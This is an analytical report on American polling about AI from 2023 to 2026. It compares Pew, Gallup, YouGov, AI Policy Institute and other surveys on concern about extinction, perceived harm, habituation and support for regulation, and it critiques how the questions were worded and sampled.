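Pew asked a similar question in 2021, but only of the 37% who were then more concerned than excited. According to Pew Research Center (2022), 8% of them mentioned AI becoming too powerful, or about 3% of all adults. The 3% and 5% figures are hard to compare because Pew put the questions to different groups, and one asked about feelings while the other asked about risks to society. Job losses were the most common worry in 2021, at 19%, but only 9% gave them as a reason in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the growing pessimism in answers to Pew's closed question on jobs. The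 open answers are useful for showing what people have in mind at one date, but they are poor evidence of change.

Pew's main series offers only indirect evidence about extinction concern. YouGov's figure fell from 46% in April 2023 to 39% in March 2024, while Pew found general concern at 52% in the summer of 2023 and 51% a year later. That counts against the idea that extinction concern fell because people were becoming comfortable with AI in general. Pew's data show little about YouGov's two lowest readings, because both came between August 2024 and June 2025, when Pew did no interviews for this series.

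Pew's steady figure is consistent with the recovery in extinction concern that YouGov measured afterwards. The 45% who were concerned about extinction in spring 2026 could all be among the 52% who were more concerned than excited, so extinction concern could rise by 8 points without changing Pew's total. People outside Pew's concerned group can also fear for human survival. When Quinnipiac asked in September 2026 whether people were concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival", 73% were very or somewhat concerned, as Roser reports. If Pew's 52% still held that month, at least 21% of adults were concerned about human survival but not more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

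### Americans compared with other publics

Americans are among the most worried of the publics that Pew has surveyed. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports that across 25 countries surveyed in spring 2025, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. In the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, about half were more concerned. AI companies sell largely the same models in most of the 25 countries, so releases alone can't explain why the American figure is so much higher than the median.

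The American plateau is not universal either. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Silver, Wike et al., 2026), which covers a larger survey of 37 countries, describes growing awareness of AI and growing concern "in some places".

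## Gallup: two years of softening, then a reversal

The share of concerned respondents in Pew's surveys barely changed after August 2023, but Gallup's results shifted, until 2025 in the direction expected from habituation. Gallup and Bentley University have asked the same three questions about AI every spring since 2023: whether it does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both; how much people trust businesses to use it responsibly; and how it will affect the total number of American jobs over the next ten years.

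| Interviews | Adults | More harm | Equal | More good | Trust businesses with AI | Expect fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 May 2023 | 5,458 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 21% | 75% |
| 29 April–6 May 2024 | 5,835 | 31% | 56% | 13% | 23% | 75% |
| 5–12 May 2025 | 3,007 | 31% | 57% | 12% | 31% | 73% |
| 4–11 May 2026 | 3,270 | 39% | 52% | 9% | 27% | 79% |

The trust column combines "some" and "a lot". The figures come from Gallup (2023), Gallup (2024), Gallup (2025) and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The margins of error were 1.8, 2.1 and 2.8 points in the first three waves. The 2026 margin would be about 2.7 points if the weights varied as much as in 2025.

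### The case for habituation

In the summer of 2025 these figures were the best available evidence that the public was getting used to AI. The share seeing more harm than good had fallen nine points in a year, with a margin of error of 2.8 points for the change, and had stayed down for another year. Trust in businesses with AI had risen ten points since 2023, and Gallup found the increase in every major demographic group. The share who did not trust businesses with AI at all had fallen from 38% to 33% to 28%. These results also don't have the main weakness of YouGov's, because Gallup uses a probability panel, interviews at the same time each year, and reports no change of method like YouGov's move from a daily poll to a long survey.

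Gallup describes the period as two years of improving attitudes, followed by a cooling in 2026. That description fits the survey as a whole but not most of its questions. The harm share fell only between 2023 and 2024. Trust hardly changed that year, then rose eight points the next. Only complete distrust fell by a detectable amount in both years. Expectations about jobs never improved much.

Habituation would produce a steady decline, but Gallup's figures dropped once and then stayed level for a year. That pattern fits a recovery from one bad spring at least as well. Gallup's 2022 survey had no AI questions, so its baseline dates from about six weeks after the open letter and has the same problem as YouGov's.

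### An ordinary technology or a new kind of threat

Weeks after the 2025 wave, Gallup asked American adults a different question. They had to choose whether AI is "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements" and something people will learn to use to improve their lives and society, or "very different" from earlier advances and a threat to humans and society. In Gallup's *AI: Major Threat or Just the Next Tech Thing?* (2025), 49% chose each answer. Newsmax's *Gallup Poll* (2025) gives the interview dates as 2–15 June.

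Each answer combines a claim about novelty with a claim about harm. Neither fits people who think AI is unprecedented and wonderful, or people who think it is an ordinary technology that does damage. In the same survey, 59% expected AI to affect society more than the smartphone did, so at least 8% of adults must have held a mixed view, expecting that while still calling AI the latest in a long line. The threat in the question is also much milder than extinction, because lost jobs or faked videos would count as harm to humans and society.

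Gallup appears not to have repeated the question, and the AI studies listed on its website in November 2026 include no second result. The even split therefore can't show whether Americans are coming to see AI as more or less ordinary.

The question is more useful for comparing AI users with non-users. Among daily users of generative AI (programs such as ChatGPT that produce text or images), 71% called AI just another advance, compared with 35% of people who never used generative AI. Gallup inferred that acceptance might grow as use expanded.

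### Does familiarity explain the softening?

A year earlier, Gallup senior partner Stephanie Marken had similarly linked the fall in the harm share to growing familiarity with AI (Gallup, 2024). Two professors quoted in Bentley University's *More Americans trust businesses to use AI* credited the later rise in trust partly to first-hand use. According to Gallup's newsletter of 24 June 2025, the share of workers who used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year rose from 21% to 40% in two years.

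But use was growing too slowly to explain a nine-point fall in one year. Suppose that the 36-point gap between daily users and people who never use generative AI was entirely an effect of use, and that use had an equally large effect on the harm question. The fall would then require

9 / 36 = 25%

of all adults to go from never using generative AI to using it every day between May 2023 and May 2024. Even in June 2025, fewer than a third used it as often as once a week. Daily use at work doubled from 4% to 8% between 2024 and 2025, a year in which the harm share did not move.

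The age pattern doesn't fit either. Adults under 30 use generative AI the most, yet their harm share fell only from 30% to 27% between 2023 and 2024. The largest drop was among people aged 45 to 59, from 47% to 34%. Younger adults may have been less alarmed to begin with, which would make it more likely that people got used to the news about AI than that they got used to AI by using it.

Gallup also found that people who knew more about AI were generally less concerned. The exception was the 9% who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. Of this group, 31% saw more harm than good in AI, the same as the national figure, but 22% saw more good than harm, compared with 13% of all adults.

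The next two years were a better test of whether familiarity reduces worry, and worry rose along with familiarity. The share calling themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, while the harm share rose by eight points. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a survey run with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, similarly reports a significant increase in use and knowledge over the past year, little change in trust, and less optimism about the economy and jobs. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that in Gallup's global poll, wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future. Wealth or news coverage could explain that pattern, so it is weaker evidence than the American trend.

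People may also be using AI without noticing how much it has improved. Over three years of model releases, from 2023 to 2026, the share who thought AI worse than a person at driving a car fell only from 68% to 61%, and the share who thought it worse at giving medical advice fell only from 62% to 57%. If people haven't noticed the advances, they can't have grown used to them.

### The middle answer

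The share of respondents answering "more harm" fell nine points in 2024, of which six went to "equal amounts" and three to "more good". The three answers add up to 100% every year, so respondents with no opinion probably chose "equal amounts" or skipped the question.

Among people who took a side, the share seeing more harm than good fell from 80% in 2023 to 70% in 2024, then rose to 72% in 2025 and 81% in 2026. The softening and reversal therefore reflect more than people moving to and from the noncommittal answer.

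People who choose the middle answer may still worry about AI. In 2025, 83% of adults were concerned about its use in hiring decisions. Even if that included everyone who took a side on the harm question, at least 40% of adults must have been concerned about AI in hiring while also saying that AI does equal amounts of harm and good.

### The reversal

By May 2026 the share of Americans who saw AI as harmful was back at 39%, one point below its 2023 level. The eight-point rise was about twice its margin of error. Trust in businesses' use of AI fell four points, barely more than sampling error would explain. Expectations of job losses reached 79%, the highest in the series. Compared with 2023, Americans were about as likely to see AI as harmful, somewhat more willing to trust businesses with it, and more pessimistic about jobs. Opinion on all three questions worsened especially sharply among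 adults under 30.

Part of the fall in trust may have little to do with AI. Gallup (2026) found that the share who think businesses have a positive effect on people's lives fell from 65% to 61% over the same year. That wouldn't explain the rise in the harm share, because the harm question doesn't mention business. Quinnipiac polls also showed a rise, with 55% expecting more harm than good in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

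Gallup asks only once a year, so opinion could have started cooling at any time after May 2025. It probably started early, because YouGov found that views of AI's effect on society worsened between late April and late June 2025, and Gallup interviewed near the start of that period.

Within Gallup's own data, worry about jobs is the most likely cause of the reversal. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology will make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. The figure was 22% in 2023, according to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*, so this fear also eased slightly before it rose. Using AI might not reassure people, since Gallup's workplace research finds that workers who use it frequently are twice as likely to fear displacement. However, YouGov recorded no matching rise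 in concern about lost jobs, so the job explanation is plausible but unproven.

Habituation alone can't explain Gallup's reversal or YouGov's recovery. Either people had grown used to AI and then found a new reason to think it harmful, or they had never grown used to it and the alarm of 2023 had only faded.

### YouGov's low and the question of extinction

Concern about extinction in YouGov's polls reached its lowest point, 36%, in December 2024, between Gallup's two readings of 31%. The two series match closely when their spring surveys are paired.

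| Spring | Extinction concern (YouGov) | More harm than good (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 46% | 40% |
| 2024 | 39% | 31% |
| 2025 | 37% | 31% |
| 2026 | 45% | 39% |

The match between the two polls makes YouGov's dip more credible, because Gallup reported no questionnaire change like YouGov's and still found a slightly larger fall between 2023 and 2024. But Gallup's question does not mention extinction, so the match also suggests that YouGov's respondents may be expressing their general mood about AI when asked about extinction. Four pairs of readings are too few to be sure of either conclusion.

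Pew's flat series is harder to reconcile with Gallup's, because both questions are about AI in general. The most likely explanation is that many people worry about AI without thinking it does more harm than good. In June 2025 Pew found 50% of adults more concerned than excited, a month after Gallup found 31% seeing more harm than good, so at least 19% were in Pew's group but not in Gallup's. If 8% of adults, all from that group, then decided that AI did more harm than good, Gallup's figure would rise to 39% while Pew's stayed the same. The rise would reflect a hardening of opinion among people who were already concerned, which Pew's question doesn't measure.

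None of the Bentley-Gallup questions is about extinction or losing control of AI, and Gallup's other 2025 surveys, including one on AI safety rules, don't have a repeated question on extinction. The harm question is about what AI does now, and people can believe that AI does as much good as harm today while fearing what it will do later. In each of the springs compared, the share of adults concerned about extinction was six to eight points higher than the share who said AI does more harm than good. If both pollsters' figures are accurate, at least 6% of adults were concerned about extinction but didn't think AI did more harm than good.

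## The AI Policy Institute: polls of voters by an advocacy group

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked American voters in its first poll, in July 2023, about the danger that AI could destroy humanity, and it has polled on AI policy ever since. Neither Gallup nor Pew has a repeated question on that danger. AIPI is also the only one of the four main pollsters that campaigns on AI policy, so its results need more checking.

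### The institute and its methods

In its launch release, AIPI said it planned to use its polls to build relationships with lawmakers and "pressure lawmakers to take action". It argued that politicians had an incentive to support slowing AI down because a strong majority of voters wanted them to. A poll showing that voters want regulation is therefore AIPI's main campaign tool as well as a research finding. AIPI's sister organisation, the AI Policy Network, promotes AI legislation. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), a release on two polls of battleground voters, quotes only a Network official, who concludes that "we need AI legislation now".

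YouGov interviewed the voters for AIPI's first two polls, in July and September 2023. By October 2023 AIPI was running polls itself, and that month it found respondents through the online platform Lucid. For the June 2026 survey it used opt-in panels from Cint Exchange, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), though the results file lists only "web panels". AIPI used attention checks for that survey and weighted the sample by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote.

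### The founding poll

YouGov questioned 1,001 voters online between 18 and 21 July 2023, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. AIPI listed these main results:

- 62% were primarily concerned about AI and 21% primarily excited.
- 76% believed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.
- 72% preferred to slow AI development down and 8% to speed it up.
- 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, a proposal close to the statement that AI researchers had signed that May.

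The 76% is far higher than the 46% who told YouGov in April 2023 that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. YouGov conducted both polls, three months apart, so the different questions probably account for most of the gap. AIPI asked only whether AI *could eventually* pose a threat, and people can think so without worrying about it. AIPI appears not to have repeated the question, and its June 2026 survey has no question on extinction, so its polls can't show whether concern about extinction has changed.

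AIPI's release on this poll gives two figures for the share of voters who believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, 83% in the headline and 86% in the list of findings. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development* also reports 86%, along with the 7% who thought such an event unlikely, while TIME repeated the 83% a year later. The 86% figure is more likely to be correct because it was reported together with the opposing share. The difference is smaller than the margin of error.

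The sources differ more on the share of voters who wanted to slow AI down. AIPI printed 72% in the headline and the findings, but the Examiner and TIME reported 82%. Since 82% is also the share who did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, someone may have copied the wrong line. On either figure, at least nine voters wanted slower development for every one who wanted it faster.

AIPI's policy questions did not always produce unusually high support. Among the same voters, 49% supported a legally mandated pause on AI research and 25% opposed it, according to a comparison of polls by AI Impacts, a research group that calls AIPI a "pro-caution advocacy organization". The comparison also includes a YouGov poll in which 56% favored a six-month pause, and a poll by the research group Rethink Priorities in which 51% favored a pause on research after reading arguments from both sides. One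 would expect somewhat less support for a pause backed by law than for a six-month one, because it is a stronger measure, but AIPI's sponsorship did not push its figure above the others.

### The questions AIPI has repeated

AIPI has repeated few questions in comparable words. In its longest series, it has asked whether people are more excited or more concerned about the growth of AI, usually with "totally neutral" as the middle option. The figures below come from AIPI's releases and four results files: *AIPI Survey*, *AIPI Toplines* (2025), *Generic Toplines* (2026) and the June 2026 results. *AIPI Survey* is dated 3 May without a year, but its questions place it almost certainly in 2024.

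| Interviews | Sample | Concerned | Excited | Concerned, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–21 July 2023 | 1,001 voters | 62% | 21% | 75% |
| 3 May 2024 | 1,053 respondents | 58% | 17% | 77% |
| 19–21 January 2025 | 1,228 respondents | 50% | 25% | 67% |
| 17–21 January 2026 | 2,830 likely voters in ten House districts | 65% | 19% | 77% |
| 2–8 February 2026 | 3,969 likely voters in eight states | 55% | 19% | 74% |
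| 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | 56% | 18% | 76% |

Concern fell 8 points between May 2024 and January 2025, with a margin of error of 6.0 points for the change. It also fell among people who took a side, so the drop did not come from more people choosing the neutral answer. AIPI's lowest reading came between YouGov's two lowest readings on extinction, in December 2024 and March 2025. Because AIPI used different panels and a different question, this timing supports the view that the dip in worry about AI that winter was real.

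The later recovery is less certain. Concern rose 6 points from January 2025 to June 2026, with a margin of error of 5.5 points, but AIPI changed its method between the two polls. It added the words "about the risks" after "more concerned" and moved the question from first to 24th, after items on bioweapons, nuclear attacks and losing control of AI. It also switched to likely voters. Any of these changes could have raised the share who were concerned.

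The choice of places to poll seems to matter even more. The two battleground polls of early 2026 were about two weeks apart, and the concerned share differed by 10 points, three times the margin of error. One covered voters in ten closely contested districts and the other voters in eight states, so some difference is expected, but the gap is larger than the whole rise measured from January 2025 to June 2026.

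AIPI has also repeated three questions that each asked respondents to choose between two of three policies: mandatory safety standards, no regulation, and a temporary ban on systems beyond the current level.

| Interviews | Standards or no regulation | Standards or a ban | A ban or no regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 73% to 7% | 58% to 20% | 48% to 18% |
| January 2026, ten House districts | 81% to 8% | 64% to 22% | 62% to 20% |
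| June 2026 | 78% to 8% | 66% to 21% | 63% to 17% |

Voters who stopped being undecided mostly split the way other voters already had. Support for a ban over no regulation rose by 15 points in a year and a half as the undecided share fell from 34% to 19%, but among people who chose a side it rose only from 73% to 79%, slightly more than the margin of error. On the other two choices, 91% of people who chose a side preferred standards to no regulation in all three polls, and 74%, 74% and 76% preferred standards to a ban.

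AIPI also softened the standards option. In the January 2025 version, companies could release a model only after a government oversight board had certified it. The 2026 version has no board, and it replaces cyberattacks with AI "evading human control" in the list of dangers companies must prevent. So although the figure stayed at 91%, respondents were judging a milder policy in 2026.

The other repeated questions cover short periods or different populations. The September 2023 figures come from the AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, and the June 2024 figure from TIME.

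| Policy or priority | Dates | For and against |
|---|---|---|
| Make it illegal to export powerful AI models to adversaries | May 2024, June 2024, January 2025 | 64–13, 63–14, 63–15 |
| Keep AI from bad actors rather than spread its benefits | September 2023, May 2024 | 65–22, 66–19 |
| Focus on unknown, more dangerous threats rather than known, weaker ones | September 2023, May 2024 | 46–22, 53–19 |
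| Restrict Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing | September 2023, May 2024 | 73–9, 61–10 |
| Require safety tests before release | January 2026 (House districts), June 2026 | 76–10, 71–13 |
| Control exports of AI software and hardware | January 2026 (House districts), June 2026 | 50–23, 64–16 |

Support for an export ban barely changed between May 2024 and January 2025, while concern fell by 8 points. This fits the expectation that people can become less worried about a technology and still want rules for it, although support for an export ban also reflects feelings about China.

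Other questions look repeated but had different answer options. The AI Policy Institute reported in October 2023 that 75% of voters wanted the government to do more to regulate AI, 18% thought it had done enough and 6% thought it had done too much. In January 2024, 77% wanted the government to do more and 23% wanted it to do less. The January question had only those two answers, according to *Artificial Intelligence Public Polling* (2024), a summary of AI polls by the communications firm Seven Letter. The 23% is about equal to the earlier 18% and 6% combined, so opposition to regulation probably didn't grow.

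AIPI's polls are therefore much better evidence of the level of support for regulation than of how that support has changed. Large majorities of the voters who take a side have preferred regulation to none in each poll since 2023. The polls cannot measure whether that majority has grown or shrunk by a few points.

### How the forced choices work in the June 2026 survey

AIPI's June 2026 report relies mainly on questions that make voters choose between two policies. Voters asked only whether to regulate AI can agree without giving up another policy. Forced choices also separate support for a policy from dislike of the alternative. Likely voters chose mandatory standards over no regulation by 78% to 8% and over a ban by 66% to 21%. When AIPI left out standards, three times as many chose the same ban, preferring it to no regulation by 63% to 17%. AIPI concluded that this support reflected opposition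 to leaving AI unregulated more than a desire for a ban.

Questions about data centers produced a similar result. Support for a ban on new ones in the respondent's community was 57% when the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, but 38% when the alternative was data centers with guardrails. AIPI worded the ban identically both times.

The three headline choices, printed in full in AIPI's results file, describe each policy without arguments on either side, although AIPI's report describes these central questions as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached". The standards option mentions two dangers it would guard against, bioweapons and AI that evades human control. The no-regulation option says only that users would be responsible for illegal activity and that producers would face no additional rules. It leaves out the case against regulation that AIPI gives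 in its own report: faster drug discovery, wider access to legal and medical expertise, the chance for small businesses to operate on a larger scale, and competition with China.

Other questions in the survey do print both sides, usually as what "supporters say" and what "critics" or "opponents" say. Support is lower there:

| Proposal | Arguments from both sides | Support | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
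| Mandatory standards rather than no regulation | no | 78% | 8% |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | yes | 71% | 13% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, rather than light-touch oversight | yes | 68% | 20% |
| A formal safety review before release | yes | 65% | 19% |
| Government testing for national-security risks | yes | 59% | 23% |

The proposals differ, so the opposing arguments can't explain the whole gap. A majority of voters still favors oversight after reading arguments against it, but no longer by nearly ten to one. The 59% to 71% range is the fairer summary of what voters think after reading some of the drawbacks.

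### Objections and the institute's answers

A sponsor with a cause can bias a poll through the wording, the order of questions, the sample, or the choice of what to publish. AIPI says in its June 2026 report that its questions use neutral ordering and balanced framing, and that none of them pushes an advocacy position. At least one item is a clear exception, because it asked voters whether they agreed both that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. The item drew 84% agreement, but voters who doubted the risk and still wanted Congress to be careful could not say so. The 86% who wanted a guaranteed "off switch" were responding to a question that gave no cost or mechanism for it.

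AIPI's May 2024 poll shows how much question design matters. When respondents had to choose between faster and slower AI progress, with no middle option, 83% chose slower. In the same survey, only 50% agreed that it would be a good thing if progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", and 33% disagreed. The 83% includes many people who would probably have been content with the current pace.

A dispute in California tested the effect of sponsorship more directly. In 2024 the state legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would require developers of the largest AI models to conduct safety tests and make them liable for catastrophic harm. An AIPI poll found 59% of California voters in favor and 20% against. Critics objected to the wording of such polls, so AIPI wrote a new questionnaire with an economist who opposed the bill. More than six in ten voters still supported it, according to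 AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. In another statewide poll in August 2024, likely voters were told that burdensome regulations of this kind might drive companies and jobs out of California, and 28% supported the bill while 46% opposed it.

The joint poll is AIPI's best evidence against the charge that it asks leading questions, because an opponent helped write the questions and support did not fall. However, it covers only one state and one bill. The hostile result also shows that opinion on a bill few people had studied could swing by more than 30 points toward the pollster's side, depending on how the bill was described.

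Selective release is harder to check. AIPI published the full wording and results of the June 2026 survey, so readers can see its weak questions as well as its strong ones. Its release on the battleground polls quoted the 55% of voters in the Senate states who were concerned and left out the 65% in the House districts, which would have helped its case more. Readers still cannot tell from this whether AIPI has run polls that it never published. AIPI has also reported results carelessly. In June 2024 it reported that 80% of voters preferred mandated safety measures and "only 24%" preferred self-regulation. These figures add up to more than 100%, so they cannot be shares of a single choice.

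AIPI addresses the change of supplier by citing a 2023 study in which YouGov repeated some of AIPI's questions, with the same wording and target population, and got results that "tracked closely". The report gives no figures from the study. Even a close match would validate the panels of 2023, not those of 2026. The study also can't answer the objection about wording, because YouGov used the same wording.

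### Verasight and the Future of Life Institute

A week after AIPI's survey, the commercial polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about AI regulation. It paid for the survey itself and recruited its panel partly by random mail and text messages and partly through online advertising. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (July 2026) reports that 89% supported making companies disclose safety-test results, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% supported letting the government block the release of a risky system.

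Verasight's shares are all higher than AIPI's for comparable proposals, but Verasight made agreement easier. The regulation questions in its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) had no "not sure" answer and included no arguments against the policies. The gap narrows when AIPI's undecided voters are left out, with 85% of the rest supporting mandatory safety tests and 77% a formal review. The two polls had similar results on whether the government or the companies should have the upper hand over safety. Among respondents who chose one or the other, 75% chose the government in Verasight's poll (49% to 16% of all respondents) and 72% in AIPI's (62% to 24%).

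Verasight's respondents were also about as worried as AIPI's about losing control of AI. When asked about AI systems that humans can no longer control or shut down, 46% were very concerned and 39% somewhat concerned, a total close to the 84% who agreed with AIPI's loaded statement. Verasight's only answer for unconcerned people was "not at all", which probably led some mildly doubtful people to choose "somewhat".

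The comparison gives little sign that AIPI's sponsorship inflates support for regulation beyond what a neutral firm finds with simple questions. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is consistent with this. Majorities in both parties were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but still favored five regulatory proposals before Congress. AIPI's polls may understate how many people have no firm opinion. On who should have the final say over safety, 35% of Verasight's adults were not sure, compared with 14% of AIPI's likely voters on a similar question, though this may be because voters follow politics more closely.

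The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the advocacy group behind the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, has also sponsored polling. It is not fully independent of AIPI, since it released AIPI's first SB 1047 poll in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024). For FLI's own 2025 survey, the polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October. Before the main questions, respondents read descriptions of "Expert-level" and "Superhuman" AI, including the claim that the first might lead to the second within months or even weeks.

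In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 64% of respondents thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or should be developed only after someone confirms that it can be controlled and made safe. Two-thirds rated possible human extinction as a good reason not to build it, and almost the same share rated solving major scientific problems as a good reason to build it. The published margin of error of 2.2 points is too small because it is the margin for a simple random sample of 2,000 and ignores the effect of weighting. Bryson Gillette polled voters again in October 2026, and *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The two polls used different questions and sampled different populations, so their results don't form a trend.

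Just under two-thirds of the adults in the 2025 survey supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Respondents rated each approach separately, so many must have supported both. AIPI made respondents choose between regulation and a temporary ban almost identical to that pause, and 66% chose regulation while 21% chose the ban.

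## Support for regulation

AIPI has repeated too few questions with the same wording to show whether support for regulation has grown, but other pollsters have repeated more. A fall in support would be evidence for habituation, but no question repeated with the same wording shows a fall larger than sampling error.

### YouGov's list of industries

YouGov has repeatedly asked whether each industry on a long list, including AI, should be more regulated, less regulated or left as it is. *Regulation of Industries* (2023) covers early February 2023, more than a month before GPT-4 and the open letter, so this series has the early baseline that YouGov's extinction series lacks. The next two rows below come from *Regulation of Industries* (2024) and *Industry regulation* (2025). In spring 2026, YouGov asked about AI by itself, in the long survey that ended with the extinction question.

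| Interviews | Setting | People asked about AI | Much more | Somewhat more | No change | Less | Not sure | More, leaving out "not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–10 February 2023 | list of 44 industries | 2,000 | 33% | 25% | 16% | 10% | 16% | 69% |
| 9–12 September 2024 | list of 40 | 1,124 | 49% | 23% | 8% | 5% | 14% | 85% |
| 25–27 August 2025 | list of 42 | 512 | 50% | 21% | 8% | 7% | 14% | 83% |
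| 31 March–2 April 2026 | AI alone | 1,099 | 48% | 27% | 9% | 4% | 11% | 85% |

The share wanting more regulation rose from 58% to 72% between the first two waves, a change with a margin of error of about 4.2 points. YouGov (2024) reports a 15-point rise, probably because it subtracted unrounded figures. All of the increase was in the strongest answer, "much more", which gained 16 points while "somewhat more" lost 2. The share wanting no change or less regulation halved, from 26% to 13%, and the undecided share hardly moved, so the rise came mainly from people who had been content with the existing rules or had wanted fewer.

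Since then, support has been roughly level. The dip to 71% in August 2025 is well within the margin of error of 6.6 points. Support in spring 2026 was 75%, 3 points higher than in September 2024, which is also within the margin of error of 4.8 points.

The spring 2026 question has the same five substantive answers as the others, but its wording differs slightly. It refers to "artificial intelligence (AI)", while the earlier lists referred to "the following industry". Someone could want rules on how people use AI without wanting more rules for the companies that build it. On the lists, respondents also judged AI beside other industries, 43 of them in 2023 and about 20 in the two later waves. In spring 2026, the question came seventh, right after one about whether people trust AI to make ethical decisions or give accurate information, which could have reminded respondents of AI's failings.

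YouGov's questions about the technology industry offer a rough check on the effect of the list. YouGov's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) asked about "the technology industry" by itself in March 2024, and 58% said it should be more regulated. When the industry appeared in a list, the share was 53% in September 2024 and 60% in August 2025. The March result falls between the two, so asking about an industry by itself doesn't seem to add many points. The 75% is best treated as roughly the same level as the 72%, rather than a further rise.

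Support for regulation did not rise and fall with concern about extinction. In September 2024, 72% wanted more regulation, although extinction concern was near its low. Concern later rose again, but support for regulation stayed within a few points of its September 2024 level. YouGov did not ask about AI on the list between February 2023 and September 2024, so support could have peaked in the spring of 2023 and then fallen to 72%, which was still far above its starting point.

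### Would people regulate anything?

In 2024, more people wanted regulation increased than reduced for every one of the 40 industries, and YouGov had found the same for all 44 in 2023. This is a serious objection to reading much into the 72% figure for AI, which could reflect a general tendency to answer "more regulated" and have little to do with AI.

| Industry, September 2024 | More regulation | Less regulation | Not sure |
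|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 72% | 5% | 14% |
| Pharmaceutical | 66% | 10% | 10% |
| Social media | 60% | 15% | 10% |
| Firearms | 57% | 20% | 7% |
| Airlines | 55% | 9% | 14% |
| Technology | 53% | 10% | 15% |
| Cannabis | 38% | 33% | 11% |
| Restaurants | 31% | 14% | 14% |
| Fashion | 20% | 17% | 21% |

In the poll, 72% of people wanted more regulation of AI, compared with an average of 43% for the 39 other industries. A general preference for regulation could therefore account for well over half of the support for regulating AI. But support varied by industry, from 20% for fashion to 72% for AI, and it was 19 points higher for AI than for the technology industry. AI also had the smallest share of people wanting less regulation.

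The objection is much weaker against the trend, because a general taste for regulation should have raised support for regulating other industries along with AI, and it didn't. For the eleven other industries alphabetically from advertising to dairy, the average change between February 2023 and September 2024 was zero. Outside AI, the largest shifts YouGov reported were a rise of 8 points for groceries and falls of 11 for professional sports and 8 for entertainment. In 2024 each person rated only half the list, which might have changed the answers, but it would have changed them for dairy and airlines as well.

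AI's lead looks slightly smaller in the August 2025 wave, where 69% wanted more regulation of pharmaceuticals, only 2 points fewer than for AI. The average for the other industries had risen to 46%. Only 512 people rated AI, so the narrowing could easily be due to chance.

Respondents may assume that AI, being new, has hardly any rules, so asking for more is easy. Medicines had demanding rules long before 2023, so wanting them tightened is a more specific request. AI was already among the top three industries for regulation support in February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old and many Americans had never used it. Some of the support therefore came before most people had much experience with the product.

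### Whether the government is doing enough

Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 74% of adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, up from 69% eleven months earlier. Quinnipiac uses live interviewers who call random telephone numbers, rather than an online panel. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a margin of error of 3.3 points for the 1,397 interviews of March 2026. If the earlier poll was as precise, the margin for a change at this level of support is about 4.2 points, so the 5-point rise just exceeds it. Part of the rise came from a drop in the share of people with no opinion. Among those with an opinion, the share saying "not enough" rose only from 82% to 85%, which is within sampling error.

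The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a probability panel whether the government has done too little, too much or about the right amount. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% answered "too little" in the first wave. The share was 68% in the second wave, according to Annenberg's topline report of August 2026. Two other organisations have asked similar questions. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found that 66% wanted more regulation in October 2026, up from 60% the previous December (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The news service The Center Square reported a poll of 2,585 registered voters in June 2026.

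| Pollster | Interviews | Too little, or wants more | Enough, or about right | Too much, or wants less | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | April 2025 | 69% | 15% | – | 16% |
| Quinnipiac | March 2026 | 74% | 13% | – | 13% |
| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | 65% | 26% | 8% | 1% |
| Annenberg | June–July 2026 | 68% | 22% | 8% | 1% |
| The Center Square | June 2026 | 45% | 23% | 13% | 19% |
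| Navigator | December 2025 | 60% | – | – | – |
| Navigator | October 2026 | 66% | – | 12% | – |

A dash means that the pollster did not offer that answer or that its article did not include the figure. The Center Square's 19% is 100% minus the total of its three published answers.

All three pollsters that polled twice recorded a small rise in support for regulation. Navigator's 6-point rise would barely exceed sampling error if its samples were about as precise as YouGov's.

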